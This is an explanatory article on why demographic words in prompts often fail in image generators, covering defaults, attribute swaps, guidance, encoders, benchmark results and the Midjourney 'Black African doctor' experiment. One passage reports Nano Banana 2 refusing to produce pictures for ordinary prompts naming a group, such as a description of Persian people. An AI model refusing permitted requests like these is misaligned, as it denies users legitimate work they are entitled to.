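# When Explicit Demographic Instructions in Prompts Backfire in Generative Models

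## How a demographic word in a prompt reaches the picture

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many prompts contain a demographic instruction, meaning words that name the gender, race, ethnicity, nationality or age of a person in the picture. Language models, which produce text, receive such instructions too, for instance when someone asks for a short story about an elderly Korean fisherman. Users expect the attribute to appear on the person they named it for and the rest of the output to stay the same. An instruction backfires when the attribute does not appear where it should, or when naming it changes something the user did not mention.

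### Four ways for one request to fail

Given the prompt "a doctor treating a boy", an image generator might usually draw the doctor as a white man. This is its default, which is what it depicts most often when the prompt leaves an attribute open. The prompt "a Black woman doctor treating a white boy" specifies a different race and gender for the doctor.

A model may produce its default, such as a white man, even when the prompt asks for someone else. It may also give the requested races to the wrong people, so that a prompt for a Black doctor treating a white boy produces a white doctor treating a Black boy. This error is a swap. Two related errors are dominance, in which one person's attributes appear on everyone in the scene, and blending, in which one figure shows a mixture of both people's attributes.

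A picture can also show both people correctly but get other details wrong. The hospital may become a bare village clinic, or the doctor may wear a patterned headwrap, although the prompt mentions neither and "doctor" without a demographic word would have produced neither. Finally, some products use a language model to edit or expand the prompt before it reaches the generator, often without showing the user. A hidden instruction to diversify can then turn the white boy into an Asian one.

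Ordinary bias under an open prompt is a different problem from a demographic instruction that backfires. If someone types "a doctor" and gets a white man, the picture isn't wrong, since any doctor fits the prompt. The bias shows only across many pictures, and people can disagree about what the balance should be. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator then built into ChatGPT, that its own tallies imply no single correct balance. Once the user writes "Black woman doctor", a single picture can be wrong by not showing one. OpenAI expects the model to follow the attributes a user specifies, even where the result is historically inaccurate. A picture that places her in a village clinic the user didn't ask for is a less obvious case, because it matches every word of the prompt. It still counts as backfiring, since the demographic word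 brought in the clinic.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems by holding a scene fixed and varying only the attribute. The generator Qwen-Image defaulted to a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When the prompt was changed to "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every sampled image, which is a backfire.

### Open prompts and defaults

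Research on what image generators draw by default began with the first widely available systems. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "portrait of a friendly person", using 32 adjectives. These prompts are under-specified because they don't state the person's gender, skin colour or age, so the generator must fill these in from patterns in its training data. Given only "portrait of a person", all three systems leaned towards young and lighter-skinned faces. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew mostly women, while DALL-E 2 drew mostly men. The adjective "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three. The samples were small (24 baseline pictures per system), and the researchers called their results preliminary.

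Part of the explanation Fraser and colleagues give is that people who caption the pictures used to train generators tend not to mention what they take for granted. The researchers cite an earlier finding that captions in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, rarely gave a baby's race unless the baby was Black or Asian. A model that learns from such captions is trained on many pictures of white babies labeled just "baby" and few labeled "white baby".

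Defaults have since weakened but not disappeared. For open prompts about individuals, OpenAI found that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 depicted were men and 90% were white, compared with 79% and 67% for its 2025 successor. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) includes test results for sexual content, hate, violence and similar categories, but none for demographic representation.

A default is, strictly speaking, a set of probabilities. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, write it as

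$$p_i(x) = \Pr\big(\phi(Y) = i\big),$$

where x is the prompt, Y a picture the model produces for it, and φ the annotator, human or automatic, that assigns the picture a label i such as "woman". A user of a commercial generator does not know these probabilities in advance. Nor does naming the attribute reliably push one of them to 100%: Jiang and colleagues, whose experiments covered recent generators such as Qwen-Image-2512 and Flux-2-dev, report that direct requests for a protected attribute can still fail. The φ in the definition matters too. Every figure about defaults or success describes a generator and an annotator together.

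### From the words to the picture

If a product rewrites prompts, it does so before generating the image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a "prompt enhancer" that refines the input when the generator has the required ability but the wording fails to bring it out. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the mover prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. When they supplied the stereotype to avoid, the model returned "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender." If the generator receives only the rewritten text, an attribute dropped in rewriting cannot be restored later. Audits can measure how often commercial rewriting changes who appears in the picture.

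The text encoder then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The vector also reflects the token's context, so "white" before "boy" gets a different vector from "white" before "coat". According to *DiT-Reward* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large combines the output of three encoders. Two are versions of CLIP, a type of model trained to match pictures with captions, and the third is T5, which was trained on text alone.

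Most image generators with published designs are diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this dozens of times until a picture remains.

The words affect the picture through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the network computes how well each small region of the unfinished picture matches each token in the prompt. It converts each region's scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from the tokens into the region in those proportions. A region where the doctor's face is forming might draw heavily on "doctor" and "woman", somewhat on "Black", and a little on "boy". *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), an early diffusion model from OpenAI, feeds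 the token vectors into every attention layer of the network, so the prompt affects the picture many times per step.

Attributes can end up on the wrong person because each region of the image can draw on several words at once, to different degrees. If a prompt describes a Black doctor and a white boy, the model keeps no separate record of which word describes whom. The link depends entirely on how well the encoder's vectors and the learned match scores capture it, so a region of the doctor's face can also draw on "white".

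### Guidance

Left to this process alone, a diffusion model follows prompts rather loosely. Developers therefore add guidance, a setting that pushes the output towards features that distinguish the prompt from images in general. The usual version comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers blank out some of the captions (a fifth of them in the last phase of GLIDE's training), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

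$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

Here x_t is the unfinished picture, c the prompt and ∅ an empty prompt. The term in square brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. With w = 0 the program ignores the prompt, and with w = 1 it uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it overshoots, moving further in the direction of the prompt than the network's own prediction would. Common settings are well above 1: Dai and colleagues ran Qwen-Image at 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 7. (Ho and Salimans write the formula differently, so that their w is smaller by one. The values below follow the formula above.)

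If the network's predictions were exact, guidance would favour pictures in proportion to

$$p(x)\; p(c \mid x)^{w},$$

that is, how common a picture is overall, times how strongly it suggests the prompt, raised to the power w. As w grows, the second factor takes over, and pictures that could only belong to this prompt crowd out those that merely fit it. Real networks are not exact, and Ho and Salimans stress that the analogy is loose, but their measurements go the same way. On small pictures of ImageNet categories such as dog breeds, raising w from 1 to 5 lifted the Inception score, which rewards pictures that a classifier can label with confidence, from about 54 to 260. Over the same range the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of generated pictures with real ones and gets worse as the set loses variety, rose from 1.8 to 26. The best distance came at 1.1, with hardly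 any guidance. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours.

Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some part of the data is underrepresented, though they did not test pictures of people. With a demographic instruction, the risk is that the features that best distinguish a group's pictures get the most weight, whether or not they are typical of the group. Raising w may not correct a persistent default, because the formula amplifies the effect of the whole prompt and has no separate term for "woman". If the prompted prediction for "a woman mover" already leans towards a man, a larger w can strengthen that lean.

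### Generators built on multimodal language models

Since 2025, several developers have replaced the older text encoders with multimodal language models, which process both text and images. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, partly because its representations of language and pictures are already aligned, unlike those of a text-only model (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The language model generates no text in this role. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) explains that in the related editing system, the language model processes the input once and the diffusion model receives the numbers from its final layer. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a newer language model in the same way, accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens, and processes text and image tokens together in one network.

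A better encoder does not by itself make a generator follow instructions more closely. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) compares four versions of one model, each trained from scratch, that combine two encoders with two ways of feeding in the text. With the older method, which feeds text to the picture regions through a separate attention step, the multimodal encoder scored 65.5 on GenEval, a test of instruction following, and a text-only encoder scored 67.3. When text and image tokens went through the network together, the multimodal encoder scored 68.5, higher than the text-only encoder. These gains are only a few points on general instructions, and Qwen-Image, the generator that drew a man for "a woman mover", has a multimodal encoder.

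OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o generator is instead autoregressive. It produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, inside the same model that conducts the chat. OpenAI declined to say whether its later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. Explanations based on the guidance formula therefore apply to the open diffusion models but may not apply to ChatGPT.

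### Who decides what the picture shows

The usual measure of whether an instruction worked is the success rate, the share of outputs in which an annotator finds the requested attribute on the right person. The generated person has no real identity to check against, so annotators can only record a perceived attribute, meaning the gender, race or age that the figure appears to have.

Human rating is the oldest method of labelling the pictures. In *A Friendly Face*, the three authors labelled every picture and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the three generators, kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender, 0.54 to 0.76 for age, and 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. They had chosen skin colour over race because they thought it more objective, but varying light in the pictures still made it harder to judge.

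Face classifiers are a cheaper way to label race and gender. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) collected 108,501 photographs of faces in seven racial groups. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and labels that two of them agreed on were used to train a classifier. On photographs from other sources, the classifier matched the crowd's label 96% of the time for gender and 82% of the time for race. The match rate for race was 93% for white faces, but only 38% for Southeast Asian faces and 25% for Latino faces.

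Newer studies use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images, to classify the pictures. Dai and colleagues showed each picture to two of these models and asked which of two attributes it depicts, with "neither" as a third option. On pictures from open prompts, one model labeled 52% with the stereotyped attribute and the other 37%. The two models gave opposite attributes to fewer than 1% of pictures. Most of the gap comes from how readily each model answers "neither", so comparing prompts under one model is safer than relying on any single percentage. Both models answered "neither" more often for scenes about race (52% and 67% of pictures) than for scenes about gender (27% and 44%).

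The FairFace classifier was less accurate on age than on race, choosing the exact age band only 54% of the time. But a wrong age band can still be close to the right one on a scale whose meaning nobody disputes, and race has no such scale. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a separate classifier on each of four face collections that use the same racial categories, then compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces. The collections differed substantially in which faces they assigned to each category. Earlier research they cite found that the labels people give also depend on their own racial identity.

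The classifiers in that study agreed most readily on faces that fit a stereotype. Among people whom annotators had labelled white, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond. An image generator that draws every member of a group with the same few stereotyped features will therefore tend to get a higher success rate than one that draws the group's real variety, because annotators can recognise the stereotype more easily.

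## When the model draws its default instead of what was asked

An image generator can draw its default instead of what the user asked for, even when the prompt names just one attribute for one person. A success rate alone can hide this failure because many requests name what the generator would have drawn anyway. If a generator draws movers as men by default, the prompt "a man mover" will produce a man whether or not the word "man" had any effect. A harder test is to request an attribute the model would rarely depict in that scene.

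### One scene, three prompts

Dai and colleagues built IMPLICIT-Bench, the source of the mover example, to compare easy and hard requests in the same scene. It has 1,831 triplets of prompts. For the mover, the neutral prompt leaves the gender open, the stereotype prompt adds "man" and the anti-stereotype prompt adds "woman", so a consistent difference between the pictures must come from the added word.

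The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs for testing language models. One pair describes either Jerome or Tom as fast and athletic. A language model turned the two names into a contrast between a Black and a white person, then wrote three prompts about someone sprinting on a track. Repeating this for the other pairs gave 4,705 candidate triplets. The researchers had Qwen-Image draw every prompt three times, each time from different starting noise, and two vision-language models scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. They kept a triplet if, according to at least one of these models, the average of

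$$\Delta x = |s_n - s_a| - |s_n - s_s|$$

was above zero. Here s_n, s_s and s_a are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures, so a positive value means that the neutral picture looks more like the stereotype picture than like its opposite.

Dai and colleagues chose these scenes because Qwen-Image had a default in them, so the success rates apply only to such scenes. Part of the measured default was due to chance. When the researchers redrew a sample of scenes from new starting noise, the average lean of the kept scenes fell from 1.73 to 1.20. Still, 61% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 9% of the rejected ones.

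Many of the triplets contain no demographic instruction. One, for example, contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one. About half fall under gender, race, age or nationality, but some of these contrast a different trait. One triplet filed under race pairs impoverished Eritrean people with wealthy ones. The overall results therefore cover many kinds of stereotypes, a large part of them demographic.

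### Success with and against the default

By the main annotator's labels, 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. Pictures showed the requested attribute 72.0% of the time when the prompt named the stereotypical one and 48.1% of the time when it named the opposite.

The gap depends heavily on how strong the default is. Dai and colleagues sorted the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, and did the same for Stable Diffusion 3 using its own pictures.

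| Generator | Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that succeed | Anti-stereotype requests that succeed | Anti-stereotype requests that produce the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None of three | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | One or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | All three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None of three | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
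| Stable Diffusion 3 | One or two | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | All three | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

When a request against the model's default fails, the picture is more likely to show the stereotype if the default is strong. On Qwen-Image, nearly all failed pictures show neither attribute in scenes with no default, but two thirds show the stereotype in scenes where the default is strongest. The requests do not fail more often as the default gets stronger. They succeed about 53% of the time whether some or all of the neutral pictures show the stereotype, and less often where none do. On Stable Diffusion 3, anti-stereotype requests in the scenes with the strongest default produced the stereotype more often than the requested attribute.

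Success rates are low in scenes without a default because some contrasts are hard to draw or to recognise. In one triplet, an Italian or an American person is next to a bowl of spaghetti, and little in such a picture could show which nationality was requested. To find which contrasts pictures can show, Dai and colleagues counted how often both explicit prompts of a triplet succeeded from the same starting noise. Both succeeded in 57% of cases for age and 53% for gender, but in only 35% for the larger of the two race groups and 7% for nationality. A failed nationality request is therefore weak evidence of a default. Leaving out nationality and three other hard categories (socioeconomic status, disability and sexual orientation) barely changes the result for the strongest defaults, where 54.2% of anti-stereotype requests then succeed.

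The pattern also holds with a different annotator and with new starting noise. When GPT-5.4 labelled the pictures and sorted the triplets, the success rates for the strongest defaults were 97.0% and 59.4%. With new noise, they were 97.6% and 51.9% on a sample of 300 triplets. Stable Diffusion 3 was not used to choose the scenes, so a quirk of Qwen-Image can't explain the gap.

None of this proves that the default causes the failures, and Dai and colleagues present the link as a correlation. Scenes with a strong default also differ from the others in other ways. For example, if all three neutral pictures show an attribute, the generator can draw it and the annotator can see it, and that alone makes stereotype requests more likely to succeed. A causal test would have to change the default, perhaps by further training on balanced pictures, and then check whether requests against the old default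 succeed more often.

### Leading commercial generators

Dai and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but only on neutral prompts. GPT Image 2 had the strongest stereotypes of the four generators, with a mean score of 3.49 out of 5 versus 3.39 for Qwen-Image. It also drew the described scene most reliably, in 99.6% of pictures, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image and 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.

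A generator that follows prompts well may well draw a woman mover on request, even if its defaults are strongly skewed. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open generators on open prompts and on prompts that named a sex, race or age. PixArt-Σ had the defaults furthest from population statistics, yet it showed the named attribute most often, 95.7% of the time. So a generator's skew on open prompts isn't enough to tell how often it will fail on explicit ones.

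Nano Banana 2 failed differently, returning no picture for 21% of the neutral prompts and 44% of those about race. The prompts it refused on every attempt included "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook." This prompt names a group, but the benchmark counts it as neutral because it leaves a different attribute open. The researchers suspect that combining a demographic noun with a request to describe triggers the refusals.

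Other 2026 audits of commercial generators measured different things. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured the defaults of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 and found that both mostly draw young adults, with average apparent ages of 26.5 and 31.7. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) used explicit prompts that combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and ran them on 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They studied how attractive the resulting faces look, not whether each face shows the group named in the prompt. The 54% success rate for requests against a strong default is therefore a finding about Qwen-Image and may not hold for current commercial products.

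### Why the named attribute fails to appear

An image generator learns what a mover looks like from captioned pictures. If nearly all of them show men, the word "mover" adds male features to a picture, along with boxes and vans. The word "woman" in a prompt then conflicts with the male features that "mover" adds.

The training pictures could be skewed because a group is rare everywhere, or because it is common but seldom appears in certain roles. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *BiasIG*, the successor to BIGbench, using pairs of open prompts such as "rich" and "poor". If a group were simply rare, a generator should draw too few of its members for both words. Instead, all eight generators tended to draw white people too often for the favourable word and too seldom for the unfavourable one. The researchers' summary score is 0.5 when the two patterns balance and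 higher when associations dominate, and the generators scored between 0.63 and 0.66. Collecting more pictures of a group would not fix such a skew if the new pictures showed its members in the same roles.

Other words in the prompt can add to the noun's bias. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They compared each word's vector with two reference vectors, one averaged from 1,000 generated pictures of women and the other from 1,000 of men. "Pink" was close to the reference for women, while "hat" was closer to the one for men. The researchers expected the pink hat as a whole to strengthen the existing lean of "assistant" towards women.

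To measure where the pull in a prompt comes from, they defined a bias adherence score. It starts from the share of the pull towards gender k that comes from the context words and not from the main noun:

$$B_{m,k} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq m} \exp\big((\cos(c_m, c_i) + \cos(p_k, c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i} \exp\big((\cos(c_m, c_i) + \cos(p_k, c_i))/\tau\big)}$$

Here c_m is the vector of the main noun ("assistant"), the c_i are the vectors of all the words under study, including the noun, p_k is the reference vector for gender k, and τ is a scaling constant. The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions. A word therefore gets a large weight if it is closely related both to the noun and to the gender. The score itself is the largest distance of this share from one half:

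$$B_m = \max_k \,\lvert 0.5 - B_{m,k} \rvert$$

Suppose "assistant" had a weight of 1 for women, and "pink" and "hat" had a combined weight of 3. The context would then supply 75% of the total weight, and the distance from one half would be 0.25. A high score means either the noun or the context dominates. It doesn't measure the share of women in the pictures, which has to be counted in the pictures.

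Adding objects to the prompt increased the gender imbalance in the pictures for some occupations and reduced it for others. Adding "wearing a scarf" raised the imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, where 0 is an even split. Adding "carrying a briefcase" reduced it for secretaries and other roles that the generator usually draws as women. The average imbalance across occupations was 0.69 with or without the added objects, so context doesn't always make a default stronger.

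Li and colleagues then looked for where in the prompt the gender sits. They took the vector c of a word and removed the part that points in the direction s of the word "woman":

$$c^* = c - \frac{\langle c, s \rangle}{\langle s, s \rangle}\, s$$

Doing this to "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone left the gender in the picture largely unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which the meaning of a noun spreads to the words next to it. Doing it to the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced male features. When they treated both phrases at once, the picture showed a hat with nobody wearing it, because the direction for "woman" also carries much of what makes the generator draw a person.

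If several words in a prompt carry gender like this, adding a single word such as "male" may not be enough to override them. This is a plausible explanation for failed requests, but it is an inference, because the prompts in this experiment named no gender. The experiment also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model with a much weaker text encoder than Qwen-Image's.

IMPLICIT-Bench offers some support from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Dai and colleagues had a language model check 300 neutral prompts for words that hint at one side of the contrast, and it found none in only 37% of them. When a scene hinted towards the stereotype, the images leaned further towards it than those from a bare "a photo of" prompt for the same subject. When the scene hinted the other way, they leaned less. These hints may help explain why explicit requests do worse in these scenes than in plain portraits.

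Naming one demographic attribute in a prompt can shift the model's default for another. In BiasIG, the generator SDXL Turbo drew women in 51% of its pictures of a "tennis player". The share fell to 40% when the prompt added "Black", 35% with "East Asian" and 22% with "South Asian". A user who wants a South Asian woman playing tennis therefore works against a stronger default toward men than one who asks only for a woman.

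### Changing the input to weaken the default

Dai and colleagues tried two ways of weakening Qwen-Image's defaults without retraining it. One was prompt rewriting, as in the mover example. The other was steering, in which the program leaves the words alone and shifts their vectors:

$$e' = e + \alpha\,\big[\mathrm{Enc}(t_a) - \mathrm{Enc}(t_s)\big]$$

Here e stands for the vectors of the neutral prompt, Enc is the text encoder, and t_a and t_s are an anti-stereotype and a stereotype text, such as "A woman mover helping with relocation" and "A man mover helping with relocation". The difference between their encodings isolates what changes when "woman" replaces "man", and α scales that difference. The main experiments used α = 2, which doubles it.

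The researchers scored each method from 0 to 100. Pictures scored higher the less they showed the stereotype, but got zero if they no longer matched the neutral prompt. Unmodified Qwen-Image scored 27.4. With the right stereotype supplied for each prompt, rewriting added 8.6 points and the best form of steering added 9.5. When the program had to look up the stereotype in a database, it found the right one for 40% of prompts, and the best gain shrank to 2.9 points. With no stereotype supplied, rewriting didn't improve the score. For the mover, the language model added only that the person was professional and dressed in work attire.

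Steering also reduced the share of pictures that matched the neutral prompt, from 87.5% to 67.5% in its best form, while rewriting reduced it to 80.4%. The gains depend on which model scores the pictures. When a third vision-language model, InternVL3, rescored a sample of 297 scenes, its scores also showed weaker stereotypes but no significant gain on the combined scale.

These experiments used only neutral prompts, so they don't show whether steering could fix a failed request for a woman mover. But the same 297 scenes allow a comparison with naming the attribute in the prompt. Under the main scoring model, the average stereotype score was 3.22 for neutral prompts, 2.62 after rewriting, 1.83 after steering and 0.90 for prompts that named the anti-stereotypical attribute. Under InternVL3, whose scores agreed less well with human ratings, steering scored slightly lower than naming, at 1.03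 against 1.27. Explicit requests are unreliable in these scenes, but rewriting did worse than they did under both scoring models, and steering did better under only one.

### Why other tests report success above 90%

Earlier studies mostly found that naming an attribute works. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, generated 250 pictures for each of many prompts that added a gender, race or age to an occupation, and labelled them automatically. They concluded that such prompts usually help, with a few exceptions. The worst exceptions came from the first version of Stable Diffusion, which drew women in 60% of pictures of "a male administrative assistant" and 53% of "a male receptionist", and men in 24% of "a female police officer". DALL-E 2 did better: about 5% of its pictures for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed women. The FairFace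 classifier used for the labels disagrees with human labels on gender about 4% of the time, so labelling error may explain some of that 5%, but it can't explain the 60%.

Naik and Nushi also found problems in pictures that did show the requested gender instead of the default. They compared the generated pictures with photographs from an image search for the same words, and the match was usually worse when the prompt named the gender that the generator seldom drew for that occupation. DALL-E 2's pictures of "a female announcer", for instance, varied little and mostly showed East Asian women.

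Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) reported one of the highest early success rates in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*. They used Stable Diffusion to make sets of pictures that differed only in race and gender, then checked 1,200 of them by hand, 100 for each of 12 combinations. Of these, 90.8% showed the right occupation, gender and race. In another 5.2%, the gender was unclear, often because the person faced away. The checkers found no failures of race, but 12 of the 100 pictures that should have shown a Middle Eastern woman failed to show a woman, while Stable Diffusion never failed to show a Middle Eastern man.

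The 90.8% probably overstates what a user would see on the first try. Howard and colleagues generated 100 candidates for every caption, discarded those that the CLIP model scored as a poor match for their caption, and kept at most the ten best sets. They describe the 1,200 pictures as a sample of these sets but don't say whether they took it before or after filtering. If they sampled afterwards, as seems likely, the figure measures the best of many attempts.

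The eight generators in BIGbench reached similar levels without any such filter, from 87.3% for Stable Cascade to 95.7% for PixArt-Σ. BiasIG covers the same eight, none newer than 2024. Sex was the easiest attribute and age the hardest, and scenes with two people were the most difficult. The full SDXL model scored 92.5%, while three faster versions that need fewer steps scored between 87.3% and 89.0%.

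These results are compatible with a success rate near 50% in IMPLICIT-Bench, mainly because the tests contain different requests. BIGbench combines every occupation with every attribute, so "a female nurse" counts as much as "a male nurse", and many of its requests run with the default or meet no strong default at all. As an illustration, suppose that nine requests in ten succeed 97% of the time and the tenth, which goes against a strong default, succeeds 54% of the time. The average is

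$$0.9 \times 97\% + 0.1 \times 54\% = 92.7\%.$$

A test can thus show a success rate above 90% for a generator that fails nearly half the time on the requests where the instruction matters most. Tests also use different prompts. "A photo of a male nurse" has few other words that could counteract "male", and success with gender and age is generally high for plain headshots of one person.

Much of the remaining difference between the benchmarks comes from how they count unclear pictures. In BIGbench, the program asks its annotator for the sex, race or age of the most prominent person, and drops the picture if the annotator repeatedly can't tell. IMPLICIT-Bench counts "neither" as a failure. Dropping those pictures from the Qwen-Image results would raise the success rate from 48% to 74% for anti-stereotype requests and from 72% to 96% for stereotype requests. The gap between the two kinds of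 request would shrink only from 24 points to 22. Strict counting can therefore make a generator look worse at following instructions in general, but it doesn't explain why anti-stereotype requests fail so much more often.

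## When attributes land on the wrong person

A picture of one person is wrong if it lacks an attribute named in the prompt. A picture of two people can include every named attribute and still be wrong, because an attribute may appear on the wrong person. Researchers call the link between an attribute and the person or thing it describes "binding."

### Swap, dominance, blending and drift

Given the prompt "a Black doctor treating a white boy", a model that makes a swap error shows a white doctor and a Black boy. Dominance makes both people Black or both white, and blending mixes the two races in one figure. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth error, drift, in which a person loses the intended attribute without taking on anyone else's, such as when the doctor appears East Asian and the boy is still white.

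If a prompt for a Black doctor and a white boy produces two white people, "white" may have spread from the boy to the doctor, or the generator may have drawn its default doctor despite the word "Black". Prompting for each person separately helps to tell these explanations apart. If the generator reliably draws a Black doctor alone, but not beside a white boy, the problem is in combining the two descriptions.

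A swap can be random or it can restore a stereotype. Suppose a generator keeps both races but loses track of whose they are, and hands them out by chance. It would then get half its pictures right, and "a white doctor treating a Black boy" would go wrong as often as the reverse. If a stereotype decides who gets which race, the errors will pile up on one of the two prompts. The difference between the two swap rates measures this:

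$$d = \Pr(\text{swap} \mid \text{Black doctor, white boy}) - \Pr(\text{swap} \mid \text{white doctor, Black boy})$$

A value near zero suggests random confusion, and a large positive value suggests a pull towards white doctors and Black patients. Someone who tests only one of the prompts can't calculate it.

### How the generator loses track of who is who

The two prompts in that comparison contain the same words, so only word order indicates which race belongs to whom. CLIP-type training provides little incentive to learn this. The encoder is trained to match a picture with the right caption from a batch, and the wrong captions usually describe something else entirely, so recognising a doctor and a boy is normally enough. The encoder's vectors can therefore represent the words of a prompt much better than its grammar. Encoders trained on text alone, or built from language models, should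 make fewer of these mistakes, since word order matters more in their training.

*Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers as well as from its final output. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the final picture failed to combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear came out black at every intermediate layer. The paper attributes the second failure to a bias towards another colour. But black is both the bird's colour and a common colour for bears, so spillover from the bird could produce the same result. The same two explanations are possible when the doctor prompt produces two white figures.

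Even if the encoder keeps the descriptions apart, they can still mix in the attention step. Each word has a map of how strongly it influences each region of the picture. Ideally, the map for "Black" covers the doctor and the map for "white" covers the boy. But suppose the region forming the doctor's face gives 40% of its attention to "Black" and 30% to "white". That face draws heavily on both words, which can lead to blending. If "white" has the larger share on both faces, dominance becomes likely, and if the two maps switch places, the doctor is drawn as white and the boy as Black.

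Two people are probably harder for a model to keep separate than a cat and a rocket, because "doctor" and "boy" both match a region with a face. In the first steps of generation, the image is also nearly all noise, and no region clearly belongs to either person.

A repair method from 2023, SynGen, works on these maps. It aligns them with the syntactic structure of the prompt, as Tian and colleagues summarise it. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, first finds that "Black" describes "doctor" and "white" describes "boy". During generation, the program then nudges the unfinished picture so that the maps of paired words move together and those of unpaired words move apart. In simplified form, it tries to reduce

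$$L = D(A_{\text{Black}}, A_{\text{doctor}}) + D(A_{\text{white}}, A_{\text{boy}}) - D(A_{\text{Black}}, A_{\text{boy}}) - D(A_{\text{white}}, A_{\text{doctor}})$$

where A is a word's attention map and D is a distance that grows as two maps differ. This requires no retraining, but it changes only where a word acts, not which features it brings. If the encoder has already mixed some of "Black" into the vector for "boy", perfectly aligned maps will still deliver it to the boy. The same goes for other words in the prompt, such as "poor" or "sick", that the generator associates with one race.

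Another repair is to outline each person and steer each one separately. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) applies a different demographic vector inside each outline, which keeps the change out of the background and the work clothes. Its examples show groups of two to four nurses, housekeepers, sheriffs or construction workers. Without steering, the people in a group looked demographically alike, and the sheriffs, for instance, were consistently white men. The prompts named only occupations, so this similarity can't have come from a demographic word spreading from one person to another. With steering, the groups included several races and both genders. The examples don't show whether the method can give a particular person a requested race, because no prompt specified one.

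### Black doctors and white children

The best-known case of misplaced attributes is an experiment that Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens, social scientists at Oxford and Antwerp, described in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. They wanted to reverse the "white saviour" image of aid campaigns, in which a white person helps suffering Black children, so they asked Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors giving food, vaccines or medicine to white children. Oxford's Ethox Centre quotes one of the prompts: "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". The picture it shows for this prompt swaps the roles completely, with a white doctor helping Black African children.

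Most of the failures were of another kind, although the white saviour pictures made the headlines. Alenichev estimated that the doctor was white in 22 of more than 350 pictures, or about 6%, according to *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), a story by the US broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public. According to the Institute of Tropical Medicine's *Perpetuating Prejudice*, the patients had dark skin in all of more than 300 attempts. (NPR's text has "almost always" for the children, and its photo caption has "always".) Together, these counts mean that more than nine in ten pictures showed a Black doctor with Black children, which is dominance.

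Random mix-ups can't explain these numbers, since they would have produced white patients in roughly half the pictures. An inability to draw the people involved can't explain them either. In the team's tests, Midjourney succeeded when asked for only Black African doctors or only white suffering children, and failed when a prompt combined them. Midjourney also tended to make patients Black by default. Prompts such as "HIV patient receiving care", which name no race, produced 148 Black patients out of 150.

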